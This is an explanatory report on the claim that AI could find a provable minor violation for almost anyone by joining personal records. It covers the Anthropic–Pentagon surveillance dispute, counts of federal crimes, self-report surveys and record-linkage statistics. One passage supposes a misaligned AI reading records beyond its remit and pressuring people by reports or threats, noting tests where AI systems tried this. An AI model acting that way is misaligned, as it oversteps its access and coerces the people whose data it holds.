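# How AI could find minor violations by cross-referencing personal records

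## The claim and what it depends on

Cross-referencing personal records means comparing separate files about the same person, such as a tax return and a bank's report of interest, or a benefit claim and a payroll. Government agencies have done this by computer for decades, mostly to find unpaid tax and overpaid benefits. The spread of language models (AI systems trained on large amounts of text that can read and write documents) has led to a stronger claim, that an AI system with access to enough records could find a prosecutable violation for almost any person it chose. In this report, a violation is any conduct, however minor, that breaks a criminal, tax, administrative or licensing rule.

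An investigation usually starts with an offence. Somebody reports a burglary, for example, and the police look for the burglar. The offence limits the search, because most people had nothing to do with it and the police have no reason to open their bank statements. An investigation can also start with a person. The investigator reads whatever records exist about her and checks them against one rule after another until he finds one she seems to have broken. Only his patience and the law on what he may look at limit this search.

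The classic warning about this is *The Federal Prosecutor*, a 1940 speech by Robert Jackson, then Attorney General of the United States. Jackson said that no prosecutor can pursue every case, so each must choose, ideally taking the cases with the most flagrant offences, the greatest public harm and the surest proof. But a prosecutor who can choose cases can also choose defendants, and Jackson thought this was the office's most dangerous power. He said the law books held so many crimes that a prosecutor had "a fair chance" of finding "at least a technical violation" by almost anyone. That made it possible to prosecute by "picking the man and then searching the law books" for an offence.

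Jackson claimed only a fair chance of finding a technical violation, which guarantees neither a violation nor a conviction. He also mentioned putting investigators to work, which in 1940 meant paying people to spend their days on one man. The speech is still used in political arguments. The Jackson List's *The Federal Prosecutor in 1940 and in Hope Even Today* (2026) reprinted it alongside the charge that the Justice Department's present leadership acts on personal animus.

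A harsher version of the thought is "show me the man and I'll show you the crime". People usually credit the line to Lavrentiy Beria, Stalin's secret police chief, but the evidence is weak and others credit Andrey Vyshinsky, a jurist of the same period, so it is safer to treat it as a proverb. Versions in the Soviet Union and communist Poland were closer to "if there is a person, there will be an article for him", meaning an article of the criminal code. The proverb is about courts that would convict whatever the facts were, whereas Jackson's worry and the claim about AI both concern real violations.

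### Six conditions

The claim is that an AI system with enough records could find at least one provable violation for almost any person a searcher picks, with no prior suspicion. "Provable" means that the evidence would meet the legal standard, including for any intent the law requires. Two weaker claims are easy to confuse with this one. The first is that computers can find some people's violations, which is not in doubt, since tax authorities use them to do so every year. The second is that a computer could find something odd in almost anyone's records, which is quite likely true, but an oddity falls far short of proving a violation.

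An invented example shows what the strong claim needs. A teacher lets her spare room for the summer and leaves the rent off her tax return. For this to end in a penalty, six things have to hold:

1. She has broken some rule. If the law exempts small rents of this sort, the search ends here.

2. Records of it exist. A tenant who pays by bank transfer leaves a trail, and one who pays in cash may leave none.

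3. The searcher can join the records. The bank knows her by an account number, the tax authority by a taxpayer number and the letting website by an email address. Deciding which entries in different files refer to the same person is record linkage, and when it goes wrong it produces a false match, which pins a stranger's income on her.

4. A person or a program picks out the discrepancy. A discrepancy is a difference between what someone stated in one record and what another record shows: here, a return with no rent on it and an account with rent coming in.

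5. The evidence proves the case. For many offences an investigator must show that she knew what she was doing, as well as that the figures disagree.

6. Someone acts. An official has to think a summer's rent worth the trouble.

Meeting the fourth condition produces only a lead, which is a flagged discrepancy or match that no investigator has checked yet. The teacher's deposits, for example, might be a friend repaying a loan. People who speak loosely of AI "finding crimes" tend to overlook this gap between the fourth condition and the fifth.

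Each condition lowers the chance that a given violation can be proved. Suppose (these numbers are also invented) that a record of her violation exists with probability 0.5, that the searcher can then join it to her other records with probability 0.8, that the search then picks out the discrepancy with probability 0.5, and that the evidence would then prove the case with probability 0.25. The chance that all four happen is 0.5 × 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.25, or 5%. A searcher who starts from the person, however, needs to prove only one of the violations she has ever committed. If she has committed *n* violations, each with an independent 5% chance of being provable, the chance that at least one is provable is 1 − 0.95ⁿ, which is about 40% for ten violations and 92% for fifty.

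So a chain that nearly always fails to detect any single violation could still find at least one violation by most people, if most people have broken many rules. But this assumes that the checks succeed or fail independently, which makes the claim look stronger than it is. Someone who deals in cash leaves few records of anything, and one missing file can make a dozen checks fail at once. The formula also leaves out the sixth condition.

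### What AI is said to change

Long before AI, most of the six conditions could hold for a great many people, but few of them ever heard from an investigator. Part of the reason is practical obscurity, the protection people have when records about them are scattered and take a lot of work to gather. One person's divorce file may be in a courthouse, their planning application in a town hall, and their old forum post online under a nickname. Anyone may read each of these, but almost nobody reads all three. Journalists, human rights researchers and police analysts do this kind of reading for a living, and call it open-source intelligence (OSINT), meaning investigation from publicly available information. They overcome practical obscurity by hand, usually one subject at a time.

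AI is said to reduce the work of examining one person. A searcher will look into somebody when the expected gain outweighs the effort. Only a strong suspicion or a strong grudge can justify a full examination that takes an investigator several weeks, but if a machine can do it in a few minutes, people of no special interest to anyone may be examined too. David Bader, a professor at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in The Hill's *Anthropic clash with Pentagon fuels government surveillance fears* (2026) that building profiles on millions of Americans "used to be computationally impractical" and no longer is.

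Bader's remark needs some qualification. Agencies were matching millions of people's records well before language models existed, but their programs compared fixed items that somebody had chosen in advance, such as two figures for the same wage. Reading letters, messages, contracts and the rules themselves remained expensive. If AI makes that reading cheap, it mainly lowers the cost of meeting the third and fourth conditions. Interviews, hearings and trials would still cost about as much as before, so AI searches could produce leads far faster than anyone can check them.

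### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The best-known statement of the argument came out of a contract negotiation. US defence and intelligence agencies have used Claude, a language model made by the American AI company Anthropic, since 2024. According to the undisputed facts in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Anthropic's terms for the Department of Defense (which the administration calls the Department of War) always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see what the department did with the model.

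In autumn 2025 the department told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them and kept those two. On February 24, 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth set a deadline of 5 p.m. on February 27. He said that if the company still refused, the department would label it a supply chain risk and cut it off from defence work, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits.

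Anthropic's chief executive replied publicly two days later in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (Amodei, 2026). He supported using AI for lawful foreign intelligence but objected to using it for domestic surveillance. He pointed out that the government can already buy detailed records of Americans' movements, web browsing and associations without a warrant. Powerful AI, he wrote, can combine this "scattered, individually innocuous data" into a full portrait of anyone, automatically and for huge numbers of people. Lawyers call the underlying idea, that harmless facts combined can reveal more than any one of them, the mosaic theory. Amodei thinks that where such surveillance is legal, it is only because the law has not caught up.

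His sentence is narrower than the claim examined here, because it covers joining records and the cost of doing so but not violations or proof. He was also the head of a company in the middle of a dispute, and he gave no measurement to support his assertion. Still, he was describing his own firm's product, and he risked losing a large customer by doing so.

A few hours earlier, the Pentagon's chief spokesman, Sean Parnell, had stated the department's position in a reply to a Google scientist's post on X, according to the progressive news site Common Dreams. AP reported that Parnell wrote that the department had no interest in using AI for mass surveillance of Americans, "which is illegal", and wanted Claude "for all lawful purposes". He also called the contrary story fake.

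The two men were partly talking about different things. A contributor to Lawfare, a publication on national security law, objected at the time that "mass surveillance" has no specific meaning in American surveillance law. The phrase can cover legal activities, such as filming road traffic from the air, and flagrantly illegal ones, such as targeting Americans' communications in bulk without individual warrants. Parnell disclaimed the illegal kind. Amodei's example was buying and analyzing commercial data, which he said is lawful, so a promise to stay within the law does not exclude it.

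Press accounts suggest that the private talks broke down over this issue. The Decoder's *Inside the Anthropic-Pentagon breakdown* relays a New York Times report that Emil Michael, the department's chief technology officer, pressed for permission to collect and process unclassified commercial data on Americans, including location data and browsing histories. The same article cites a report in The Atlantic that adds chatbot queries, search histories and credit card transactions to the list. Scott, writing for the privacy group EPIC in *Government AI is coming for your data*, wants Congress to stop agencies from buying data from brokers and from using Americans' messages that they pick up incidentally in foreign surveillance.

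On February 27 President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced the supply chain designation. Anthropic sued in two courts under two statutes, and the results conflict. On August 27 the California court held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism. On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon on the parallel designation. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority accepted that Anthropic's intentions might be noble but thought the department could reasonably fear that the company would design Claude to refuse authorised work. The Pentagon may therefore keep removing Claude from its systems and barring contractors from using it on defence work, but the ruling does not exclude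 Anthropic from the rest of the government.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The government opposed the request on November 18, Foretek (2026) reported in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Two days later the request was still pending, and Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, judged a rehearing likely because the full court had reversed rulings for the executive in three earlier cases.

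Both lawsuits concern the government's treatment of a supplier, and neither decides whether an agency may run an AI system over purchased records of Americans. Two American civil liberties organisations did raise the surveillance issue with the appeals court, in a brief on how much data the department and other agencies collect and how AI tools add to the danger (ACLU and CDT, 2026).

### Who might do the searching

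Jackson and Amodei both had the government in mind as the searcher, and it is the strongest one. It can compel banks and employers to hand over records that no outsider sees, and it can bring charges itself. It is also subject to the most rules about what it may look at and why.

A private party might be an employer, the other side in a lawsuit, a former spouse or a political campaign. It depends mostly on OSINT and on data for sale. It cannot prosecute anyone, but it can report what it finds to an authority, publish it, or threaten to do either. The fifth condition matters much less here, because a threat can work even when the evidence would never satisfy a court. The sixth condition will probably be met, because a person who went looking for something to use is likely to use it.

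The third possibility is that a misaligned AI, meaning one that pursues aims its developers and users did not intend, searches personal records for its own purposes. In the Anthropic litigation, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California listed among the undisputed facts that language models can depart from the goals of the people who trained them, and that the risk grows when they act with little supervision. Anthropic had also warned the department of a milder failure, in which Claude gathers more information about Americans than its user meant it to. A misaligned system could read whatever its operators had connected it to, which in an office may include everyone's email, plus anything it managed to break into. It could not charge or fine anybody, so it would have to get a person to act, perhaps by sending in a report, as some AI systems have tried to do in tests,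 or by threatening the person whose records it had read.

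## How many people have broken some rule

The first of the six conditions is that the person has broken a rule. Surveys that ask people what they have done are better evidence of how many have than a count of the offences on the books, though they depend on honest answers and on people knowing what the law forbids. People who believe that nearly everyone has broken a rule usually point to the number of offences, but that number is hard to establish and would not show how many people have committed one.

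### Counting federal crimes

The United States has no complete list of its federal crimes. Title 18 of the U.S. Code, the official collection of federal statutes, deals with crime, but Congress has also put offences into laws on farming, public health and much else. In 1982 the Justice Department assigned lawyers to count them, and after two years they could only estimate that there were about 3,000. *What Is the Law?* (Surani, Gailmard and colleagues, 2025) quotes the official in charge of the count as saying that one could "die and [be] resurrected three times" without learning the true number.

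Federal crimes are hard to count partly because researchers must decide what counts as one crime. The Mercatus Center's *Quantifying Overcriminalization in Federal Law* gives the example of a paragraph in Title 18 of the U.S. Code that lists eight distinct crimes and states one penalty for all of them. This could be counted as one crime or eight. Researchers therefore tend to count sections of the Code that create at least one crime, then estimate how many crimes those sections contain.

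The most thorough count of federal crimes before language models was *Count the Code* (Canaparo, McLaughlin and colleagues, 2022), from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, and the Mercatus Center, a research centre at George Mason University. The team used a program to search the US Code for phrases that legislators use when they create crimes. Single words worked badly. Of 100 sections containing some form of "fine", only 28 created a crime, and one of the others concerned gifts of fine art to the Capitol. The team settled on 12 longer phrases, such as "shall be guilty of", and found 1,510 sections, up from 1,111 in 1994. They then counted the crimes in a sample by hand, found an average of about three per section in Title 18 and four elsewhere, and estimated a total of 5,199 crimes.

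They also tested the program for errors. Of 100 sections that it had flagged, 98 created a crime and two created civil penalties. Of 100 that it had not flagged, none created a crime, but that sample is too small to rule out many missed crimes. The program left about 47,000 of the Code's 48,367 sections unflagged. If 1% of those created crimes, the program would have missed about 470 sections, yet a random sample of 100 would still contain none of them more than a third of the time.

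A later count suggests that the program did miss several hundred. Surani and colleagues at Stanford's RegLab built the Statutory Research Assistant (STARA), which uses a language model to find every provision in a legal code relevant to a given topic. STARA first splits the code into pieces of roughly 1,000 words and adds the context needed to understand each one, such as definitions from a distant section or the first half of a sentence that continues in a numbered list. A broad keyword filter then narrows the search to several thousand candidates. The language model applies written criteria to determine whether each candidate creates a crime, and records the forbidden conduct and the penalty.

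STARA found 1,983 criminal provisions, 514 of which were not on the Heritage and Mercatus list. Congress may have passed some of those 514 after the list was compiled. The researchers checked 50 of STARA's finds by hand and 98% were correct, though the sample was so small that the true share could be nearer 90%. STARA also found 99.8% of the provisions on the older list. But both searches relied on keywords, and Surani and colleagues acknowledge that both may have missed some of the same provisions.

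An earlier version of their paper gave 2,305 provisions because the researchers had not removed duplicates. RegLab's *STARA Datasets* page gives the number of new provisions as "nearly 800", which is roughly the mistaken figure minus the Heritage and Mercatus total.

For the claim about AI, the method matters more than the total. Jackson's prosecutor picked his man and then had to search the law books, and STARA makes that search much easier. According to RegLab's *Frequently Asked Questions*, the system can now also search federal regulations and the codes of all 50 states. But *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (2026) notes that the published accuracy figures come from searches of one code at a time, not from exhaustive surveys of all 50 states.

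### Offences in regulations

Neither count includes regulations, which federal agencies write under powers from Congress. Breaking a regulation can also be a crime. *Executive Order 14294* (2025), which President Trump signed on May 9, states that the Code of Federal Regulations fills more than 175,000 pages and that probably nobody, even at the Justice Department, knows how many crimes it contains. *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, an unsigned online summary of the order, mentions an estimate in the hundreds of thousands but gives no method for it, so that figure is best treated as a guess. The order also says the regulations have "over 48,000 sections". This is suspiciously close to the number that Canaparo and colleagues gave for the U.S. Code, and the drafters may have confused the two.

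Trump's order, *Fighting Overcriminalization in Federal Regulations*, told each agency to list the regulations it could enforce with criminal penalties, along with the penalties and the state of mind a prosecutor would have to prove. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2025) says prosecutors should concentrate on people who knowingly break a regulation and cause significant harm. It discourages prosecutions for strict liability offences, which require no proof of bad intent, and the order asks agencies to consider civil penalties for those instead. According to the American Presidency Project's copy of the fact sheet, the order also strongly discourages criminal enforcement of any offence missing from the public lists, but none of this applies to immigration enforcement or national security.

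Almost a year later, the Justice Department published its own list, *Criminal Regulatory Offenses* (2026), which contains 62 offences. The department explained that it mostly enforces statutes and writes few regulations. It had told its staff to prioritise offences it had enforced, threatened to enforce or meant to enforce. A list made this way cannot confirm or refute an estimate for the whole government. Other agencies have produced lists too, including the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in its *Executive Order 14294 Report*.

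The Justice Department also announced what it would weigh before prosecuting someone for breaking a regulation: the harm, the possible gain, whether the person had expert knowledge or a licence in the field, and whether they knew they were breaking the law. This may spare many people who have broken an obscure regulation. But it is a general policy with exceptions, and the regulations remain in force, so a prosecutor could still use them.

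### "Three felonies a day"

The best-known claim about how often people break such laws is the title of a book by the lawyer Harvey Silverglate, *Three Felonies a Day: How the Feds Target the Innocent*. Silverglate argues that federal offences are so broad and vague that prosecutors can make criminals of people who had no idea they were doing wrong. Telos News' *You have committed a crime*, an opinion piece attacking the Trump administration's prosecutions of its opponents, notes that Republicans in Congress often used to cite the book. Representative Andy Biggs, for example, cited it when he introduced a 2024 bill on criminal intent.

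The title's figure of three felonies a day, or about 1,100 a year for each person, is rhetoric and does not hold up as a statistic. To establish such a rate, someone would have to follow a sample of people, record what they did, and have lawyers check each act against the statutes, including what the person knew at the time. The remark in testimony to the House Judiciary Committee that people might unwittingly break obscure laws "even daily" is also rhetoric. The writer at Telos News makes a much smaller claim, that an average professional with a mortgage, investments and fairly complicated taxes has almost certainly broken several federal statutes over the years. That claim is easier to believe, though it is also an assertion.

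Klein and Grobey (2012), in *Debunking Claims of Over-Federalization of Criminal Law*, argue that unfair prosecutions have put few if any unwitting people in prison. They say the Supreme Court has often read an intent requirement into statutes where Congress left one out, and has narrowed some of the vaguer offences. *Overfederalization*, a chapter in a collection on criminal justice reform, argues instead that vague terms and weak intent requirements expose people to more liability than the counts of crimes suggest.

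Klein and Grobey's point about prison is compatible with much of Silverglate's complaint. Few people may be in prison for unwitting offences because prosecutors rarely bother to charge them, even though they could. Federal prosecutors certainly leave most crime to others, and *The Structure of Criminal Federalism* puts their share of the country's felony prosecutions below 5%. The point about the Supreme Court is more damaging to the claim about AI, because if courts insist on proof of intent, many acts that look like offences on paper are not violations.

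Counts of federal crimes also leave out most of the rules that ordinary people are likely to break. Speeding, building a shed without a permit and working without the right licence are mainly matters of state or local law.

### What people admit to

Self-report surveys avoid the problem of counting laws by asking people what they have done. James Wallerstein and Clement Wyle published the classic example in 1947. *Ruth Cavan's Hypothetical Behavioral Continuum* (Williams, 1968) describes how they gave 1,020 men and 678 women in the New York area a list of 49 offences and asked which ones they had committed. The list ran from disorderly conduct to robbery and left out murder. Of those who answered, 91% admitted at least one offence after the age of 16. The men admitted an average of 18 offences in adult life, including an average of 8.2 among the ministers of religion, and the women admitted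 an average of 11.

Many of the offences were familiar ones. Larceny (theft) was the most common, with 89% of the men and 83% of the women admitting it. Most of the thefts were probably small, since only 13% of the men admitted grand larceny of anything other than a car. Among the men, 61% admitted motoring offences, 57% tax evasion, 46% falsification or fraud, and 23% perjury. Among the women, 39% admitted motoring offences, 34% falsification or fraud, and 17% perjury.

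The survey is good evidence that lawbreaking was common among the people who took part, but the 91% is not a reliable estimate for the whole population. Wallerstein and Wyle tried to balance their sample by social and religious group rather than drawing people at random. Nobody checked the answers, so some people may have hidden offences, and others may have confessed to things a court would not have called crimes. The survey is also nearly eighty years old, and both the law and people's habits have changed.

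Other early studies found similar results. Austin Porterfield asked 337 Texas college students about their conduct before college, and all of them admitted some offence. In the 1950s James Short and Ivan Nye compared 2,350 high school students with 320 young people in state training schools, which held juvenile offenders. The two groups' self-reported delinquency overlapped, and 22% of those in the training schools had been less delinquent than the most delinquent 10% of the high school students. Some of the acts counted, such as truancy and defying parents, were hardly violations in the sense used here.

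In the Cambridge-Somerville study in Massachusetts, social workers kept in touch with 101 boys, 40 of whom had court records, and learned of 6,416 offences. According to Williams, courts acted on only 95 of these, or 1.5%. The share was 0.6% for minor offences and 11% for serious ones. These figures suggest that violations are common, but that authorities hear of few of them or choose to ignore most of those they do hear of. More capable searching would help authorities find more violations, but would not make them act on the ones they choose to ignore.

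Researchers have since worked hard to make self-reports more reliable, as the National Research Council's *Measurement Problems in Criminal Justice Research* (2003) describes. Later surveys also show that far fewer people report serious offences. The *Sourcebook of Criminal Justice Statistics 1996* gives results from the National Youth Survey, which questioned the same group of Americans as they grew up. In 1992, when they were 27 to 33 years old, 2% of the 1,338 people interviewed reported an aggravated assault. So the claim that nearly everyone has broken the law may well be true of minor offences over a lifetime, but not of recent serious violence.

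Tax authorities can check people's conduct without relying on confessions. By auditing a random sample of returns, they can estimate what share of all returns contain errors, whereas auditing only those that look suspicious would teach them little about the rest. The share with errors differs from the share with provable violations, because some errors are honest mistakes and some cause the taxpayer to overpay. Auditors will also miss some cash income, so the true share of wrong returns may be higher than they find. Errors should be rarer where an employer or bank has already reported the income.

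### From many rules to one person

The earlier calculation for the teacher began with violations that she had already committed. The same reasoning also works one step further back, from the rules themselves. If a person breaks each rule *i* with its own probability *p*ᵢ, independently of the others, the chance that she has broken at least one of *n* rules is

1 − (1 − *p*₁)(1 − *p*₂) … (1 − *p*ₙ).

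With 40 rules and a 5% chance of breaking each, the chance of breaking at least one is 1 − 0.95⁴⁰, or 87%. Most people would then have broken at least one rule, even though 95% of people had kept any given rule.

The searcher also needs evidence. Suppose that only 30% of violations leave a record that the searcher can obtain, match to the right person and recognise. A person's chance of having a recorded violation is then 1.5% for each rule, down from 5% for any violation, and 45% for at least one of the 40 rules. If investigators can prove half of the recorded violations, the chance of a provable violation is 0.75% for each rule and 26% for at least one. With 200 such rules, the chance of at least one provable violation rises to 78%.

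These inputs are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for a real population, and small changes to them change the answer a lot. The chances also vary from person to person. A builder who takes cash and ignores permits may break dozens of rules, while a retired teacher who rents a flat and does not drive may break almost none. Violations therefore cluster in the same people, which lowers the share of the population with at least one.

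To see by how much, suppose that half the population breaks each rule with a probability of 9% and the other half with a probability of 1%. The average is still 5%, but the results change:

| Share of people with at least one | 40 rules, everyone alike | 40 rules, clustered | 200 rules, everyone alike | 200 rules, clustered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| violation | 87% | 65% | over 99% | 93% |
| violation with a usable record | 45% | 39% | 95% | 72% |
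| provable violation | 26% | 24% | 78% | 60% |

In the clustered case with 200 rules, the searcher could prove something against 93% of the less careful half but only 26% of the more careful half. A claim about "almost any person" fails on these numbers because it has to hold for the more careful half too.

Any of the counts of federal crimes would also be the wrong value for *n* in the formula. Ordinary people have no opportunity to commit many of those crimes. Others overlap, so that a single act breaks several laws. Canaparo and colleagues complain that federal crimes often duplicate state crimes or one another. Two laws against the same act give a prosecutor a choice of charges without giving the searcher two separate chances of finding a violation.

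The formula also leaves out time limits. Many offences can't be prosecuted after a legal deadline. Suppose a man commits 18 offences, the average for men in Wallerstein and Wyle's study, spread evenly over 30 years, and the deadline for each is five years. On any given day, a prosecutor could still charge him with about three of them. The prosecutor would also have to prove intent where the offence requires it. Intent is harder to prove for some offences than for others, so using one rate of proof for every rule is a simplification.

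The formula also treats a parking offence the same as a fraud. A list of 200 rules, each of which an ordinary person has a 5% chance of breaking, would probably have to include many trivial ones, because serious offences are much rarer. A longer list catches more people, but most of them for less serious offences. A search limited to offences that a prosecutor would normally take to court would catch far fewer people.

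## Joining separate records into one file on a person

The third of the six conditions is joining a person's records, which requires a way to tell that they belong to the same person. An identity number that appears in each record makes this simple. Without one, the searcher must rely on names, birth dates and addresses, which people share, change and misspell. The searcher may then miss a match and overlook a violation or, more seriously, join two people's records and make an honest person look like an offender.

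### From two lists to one

In 1946 the American statistician Halbert Dunn wrote that each person creates a "Book of Life", and that record linkage assembles its scattered pages. *(Almost) All of Entity Resolution* (Binette and Steorts, 2020) explains that Dunn saw this as a matter of office organisation. If every document carried the person's birth certificate number, a central index could bring them together. But many files share no such number, so later researchers had to compare other details.

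In 1959, Howard Newcombe and colleagues published the first computer method for linking records. They wanted to link 34,138 birth records from British Columbia to 114,471 marriage records, using names, initials, birthplaces and some ages. Most linkage programs still work in much the same way.

The program first cleans the data by putting it into a common form. It splits "John Smith lives at 23 Main St W" into a name, a street number and a street, and writes all dates in one format. It should also catch placeholder entries. *One Person, One Vote* (Goel, Meredith and colleagues, 2020) found that 14% of the records of votes cast in the 2012 US presidential election gave a birthday on the first of a month. That is about four times what chance would produce, probably because officials sometimes enter such a date when they do not know the real one.

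Next, the program narrows the candidate pairs. Comparing every birth with every marriage would have taken 3.9 billion comparisons, so Newcombe's team compared only couples whose surnames had the same Soundex code, which reduces a name to its first letter and three digits for its sound. "Ayad" and "Ayot" both become A300. The program never compares the pairs it leaves out, so a badly misspelled surname can make it miss a true match.

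The program then compares the remaining pairs field by field. It can require identical entries or allow near misses, for example by counting the letters that must change to turn one name into the other (two for Ayad and Ayot). It combines the results into a score and links the pairs that score above a threshold. A higher threshold produces fewer false matches but misses more true ones.

Newcombe's program found about 98.3% of the true matches, and about 0.7% of its links were false. That is excellent for a study of population trends but more worrying for an investigation. At the same rate, ten million links would include 70,000 false ones, any of which might put a stranger's records in somebody's file.

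### Weighing the evidence for a match

In 1969 Ivan Fellegi and Alan Sunter gave this scoring a mathematical basis, and their model is still the standard one. It uses two probabilities for each field. The first, *m*, is the chance that the field agrees when both records belong to the same person, which is below 1 because people move house and clerks make typing errors. The second, *u*, is the chance that the field agrees by coincidence when the records belong to different people. A field that agrees adds log₂(*m*/*u*) to the score, and a field that disagrees adds log₂((1 − *m*)/(1 − *u*)), which is normally negative. The score is measured in bits, and each additional bit doubles the odds that the records match.

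The score also has to allow for how unlikely a match was to begin with. If λ is the chance that two records match before anyone compares them, Splink's *The Fellegi-Sunter model*, a guide to a free linkage program, gives the total as

*M* = log₂(λ/(1 − λ)) + the sum of the field weights,

and the chance that the match is right as 2ᴹ/(1 + 2ᴹ).

Suppose an investigator uses a woman's surname and birth date to search a file of 100 million people, in which she appears once. The surname agrees for 95% of pairs of records that belong to the same person (*m* = 0.95) and for one in a thousand pairs that belong to different people (*u* = 0.001). For the birth date, *m* is 0.97 and *u* is 1 in 21,900, because 60 years have about 21,900 days. If both agree, the surname adds 9.9 bits of evidence and the birth date 14.4, for a total of 24.3. An even chance of having found the right person among 100 million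 requires 26.6 bits. The match falls 2.3 bits short, so it is right only about 17% of the time.

Counting people gives the same answer. Among 100 million people, between four and five strangers would share her surname and birth date by chance, and the investigator could have found one of them instead of her.

More fields help, though how much depends on the name. The other rows of this table use further invented values:

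| Fields that agree | Bits | Chance the match is right |
|---|---|---|
| Surname and birth date | 24.3 | 17% |
| The same, plus a first name that 1 in 200 people have | 31.8 | 97% |
| Birth date, a surname that 1 in 100 have and a first name that 1 in 50 have | 26.5 | 49% |
| Surname, birth date and the last four digits of a Social Security number | 37.5 | over 99.9% |

A program that gives every surname the same weight will overestimate the chance that two records with the surname Smith belong to the same person, because the name is so common. Splink's guide to term frequency explains how to correct for this.

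Fellegi and Sunter set two thresholds for comparing pairs of records. Their rule links the pairs above the upper threshold, rejects those below the lower one and leaves the pairs in between for a person to check. They proved that, for any chosen rates of wrong links and wrong rejections, this rule leaves the fewest pairs to check.

Adding up the weights assumes that the fields are independent, meaning that once we know whether two records belong to the same person, agreement on one field doesn't change the chance of agreement on another. This is often untrue of real records. Goel and colleagues point out that women called June were often born in June, and that many Josefinas were born on March 19, the name's feast day. First names also go in and out of fashion, so two strangers with the same first name are more likely than average to be the same age. Counting the name and the birth date as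 separate evidence therefore exaggerates the case for a match. Binette and Steorts cite research that found this does little harm when the fields distinguish people well, and more when they do not.

Linkage programs can match two records even when some details differ. In Splink's worked example, the birth date and city count against a match, but the names and email address outweigh them, and the program puts the chance of a match at 99.9%. This complicates a search for violations, because a discrepancy can be evidence both of a violation and that the records belong to different people. If a benefit claim and a payroll record give different addresses, the claimant may have lied about where she lives, or the records may belong to two women.

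### Identity numbers

A perfect identity number would have an *m* of 1 and a *u* of 0, so two records with the same number would certainly belong to the same person, and nobody would need to add up weights. Denmark's ten-digit personal number comes close. The civil registration system has given it to residents since 1968, and the tax authority, hospitals, employers and banks all use it. Joining a resident's wages to her tax return therefore only requires looking up her number, and errors come mainly from numbers entered wrongly. The number can't link records that leave it out, such as forum posts.

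Exact matching works badly when the details being compared are unreliable. Georgia used to require a voter's registration to exactly match state driving licence or federal Social Security records. Binette and Steorts note that a typing error or a different spelling could put a registration on hold.

Courts, prisons and probation services in England and Wales share no number that reliably identifies a person across all their files. The UK Ministry of Justice's *Splink Master Record* describes how the ministry links these files with a Fellegi–Sunter model, which compares names, birth dates, addresses and sentence dates. The ministry had considered fixed rules but expected them to miss too many true matches. Court staff use the links to find a defendant's probation records before sentencing. In a pilot in Essex, the ministry uses the links to find the police numbers of people on probation, and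 sends those numbers to the police every day to learn of any arrests.

A program usually matches the records automatically, though in some uses staff choose from a list of possible matches. The ministry checks the program against human judgements but does not treat those as the truth, since a person reading two records cannot always tell whether they belong to the same individual. It accepts that some links will be wrong and that accuracy may differ between groups, for example if clerks misspell some groups' names more often.

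### Voters who seemed to vote twice

American voter files are the best public test of how false matches affect a search for offenders. Voting twice in the same election is a crime, and anyone with two states' files can look for people who appear to have voted in both. The public files usually lack Social Security numbers, so the search relies on names and birth dates.

Shared names are common. The political science site Good Authority reported that where a state publishes only the year of birth, a voter has a 36% chance of sharing a name and birth year with another voter. It also found 4,333 combinations of first and last name, each shared by at least 1,000 people.

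In 2008 Michael McDonald and Justin Levitt studied New Jersey's 2004 election and found 884 pairs of votes with the same first name, last name and birth date. They simulated how many such pairs would arise by chance and estimated that 300 to 500 people had voted twice, so roughly half of the matches were probably coincidences. But their simulation assumed that birth year was independent of first name. Goel and colleagues corrected for this and for other patterns in birthdays when they studied the 2012 election. Their method gave an estimate of about 22,000 double votes, compared with about 200,000 if they had used the older method on the same data. Most of the difference came from accounting for changing fashions in first names.

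Their main sample had 104 million votes and 763,133 pairs of matching records. They estimated that about 97% of those pairs were two different people. Scaled up to the whole country, the rest came to about one double vote for every 4,000 voters.

Even that figure is probably too high, because some records were wrong about who had voted. Charles Jeter, a state legislator in North Carolina, appeared to have voted in both Carolinas in 2004. Both records were his, but his mother had signed the South Carolina poll book beside his old registration instead of her own. Goel and colleagues calculated that if clerks made such errors for 1.3% of registrations, that would explain nearly all the apparent double votes. In an audit in Philadelphia, they found a rate of about 1%.

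The Interstate Crosscheck Program put this kind of matching to official use. Participating states pooled their voter files, and the program sent each state a list of its voters who shared a first name, last name and birth date with a voter elsewhere. In 2013 it announced 1,395,074 "potential duplicate voters" in 15 states. Goel and colleagues obtained the list that Iowa had received before the 2012 election. For 34,900 of its 100,140 pairs, both states knew the last four digits of the voter's Social Security number, which strangers with the same name and birth date would share only once in 10,000 times. These are the results for those pairs:

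| Registrations that someone used to vote in 2012 | Last four digits the same | Last four digits different |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 7 | 1,476 |
| Only one | 11,972 | 4,259 |
| Neither | 14,008 | 3,178 |
| Total pairs | 25,987 | 8,913 |

Crosscheck was fairly good at finding people with two registrations, as about three-quarters of the pairs it flagged belonged to the same person. Most of these people had probably just moved, and an old registration in another state is no sign of fraud. But among the pairs in which both registrations were used to vote, the ones an investigator would look for, only 7 out of 1,483 (about 0.5%) belonged to the same person.

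The matching rule was the same in both cases, but the base rates differed because many people move between states and very few vote twice. When two registrations suggest something common, such as a move, they often do belong to one person, but when two records seem to show a rare offence, a matching error is often more likely than the offence. An investigator who tested a file against hundreds of rare violations would have this problem with each one.

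A state that acts on such lists can do a lot of harm. Indiana told its officials to cancel the older of two matching registrations. In the Iowa data, 2,542 people with two registrations had cast their only vote under the older one, so a policy like Indiana's would have put more than 300 apparently legitimate votes at risk for every double vote it prevented. About 65% of the pairs on Iowa's list were missing at least one Social Security number, so officials could not have compared the two.

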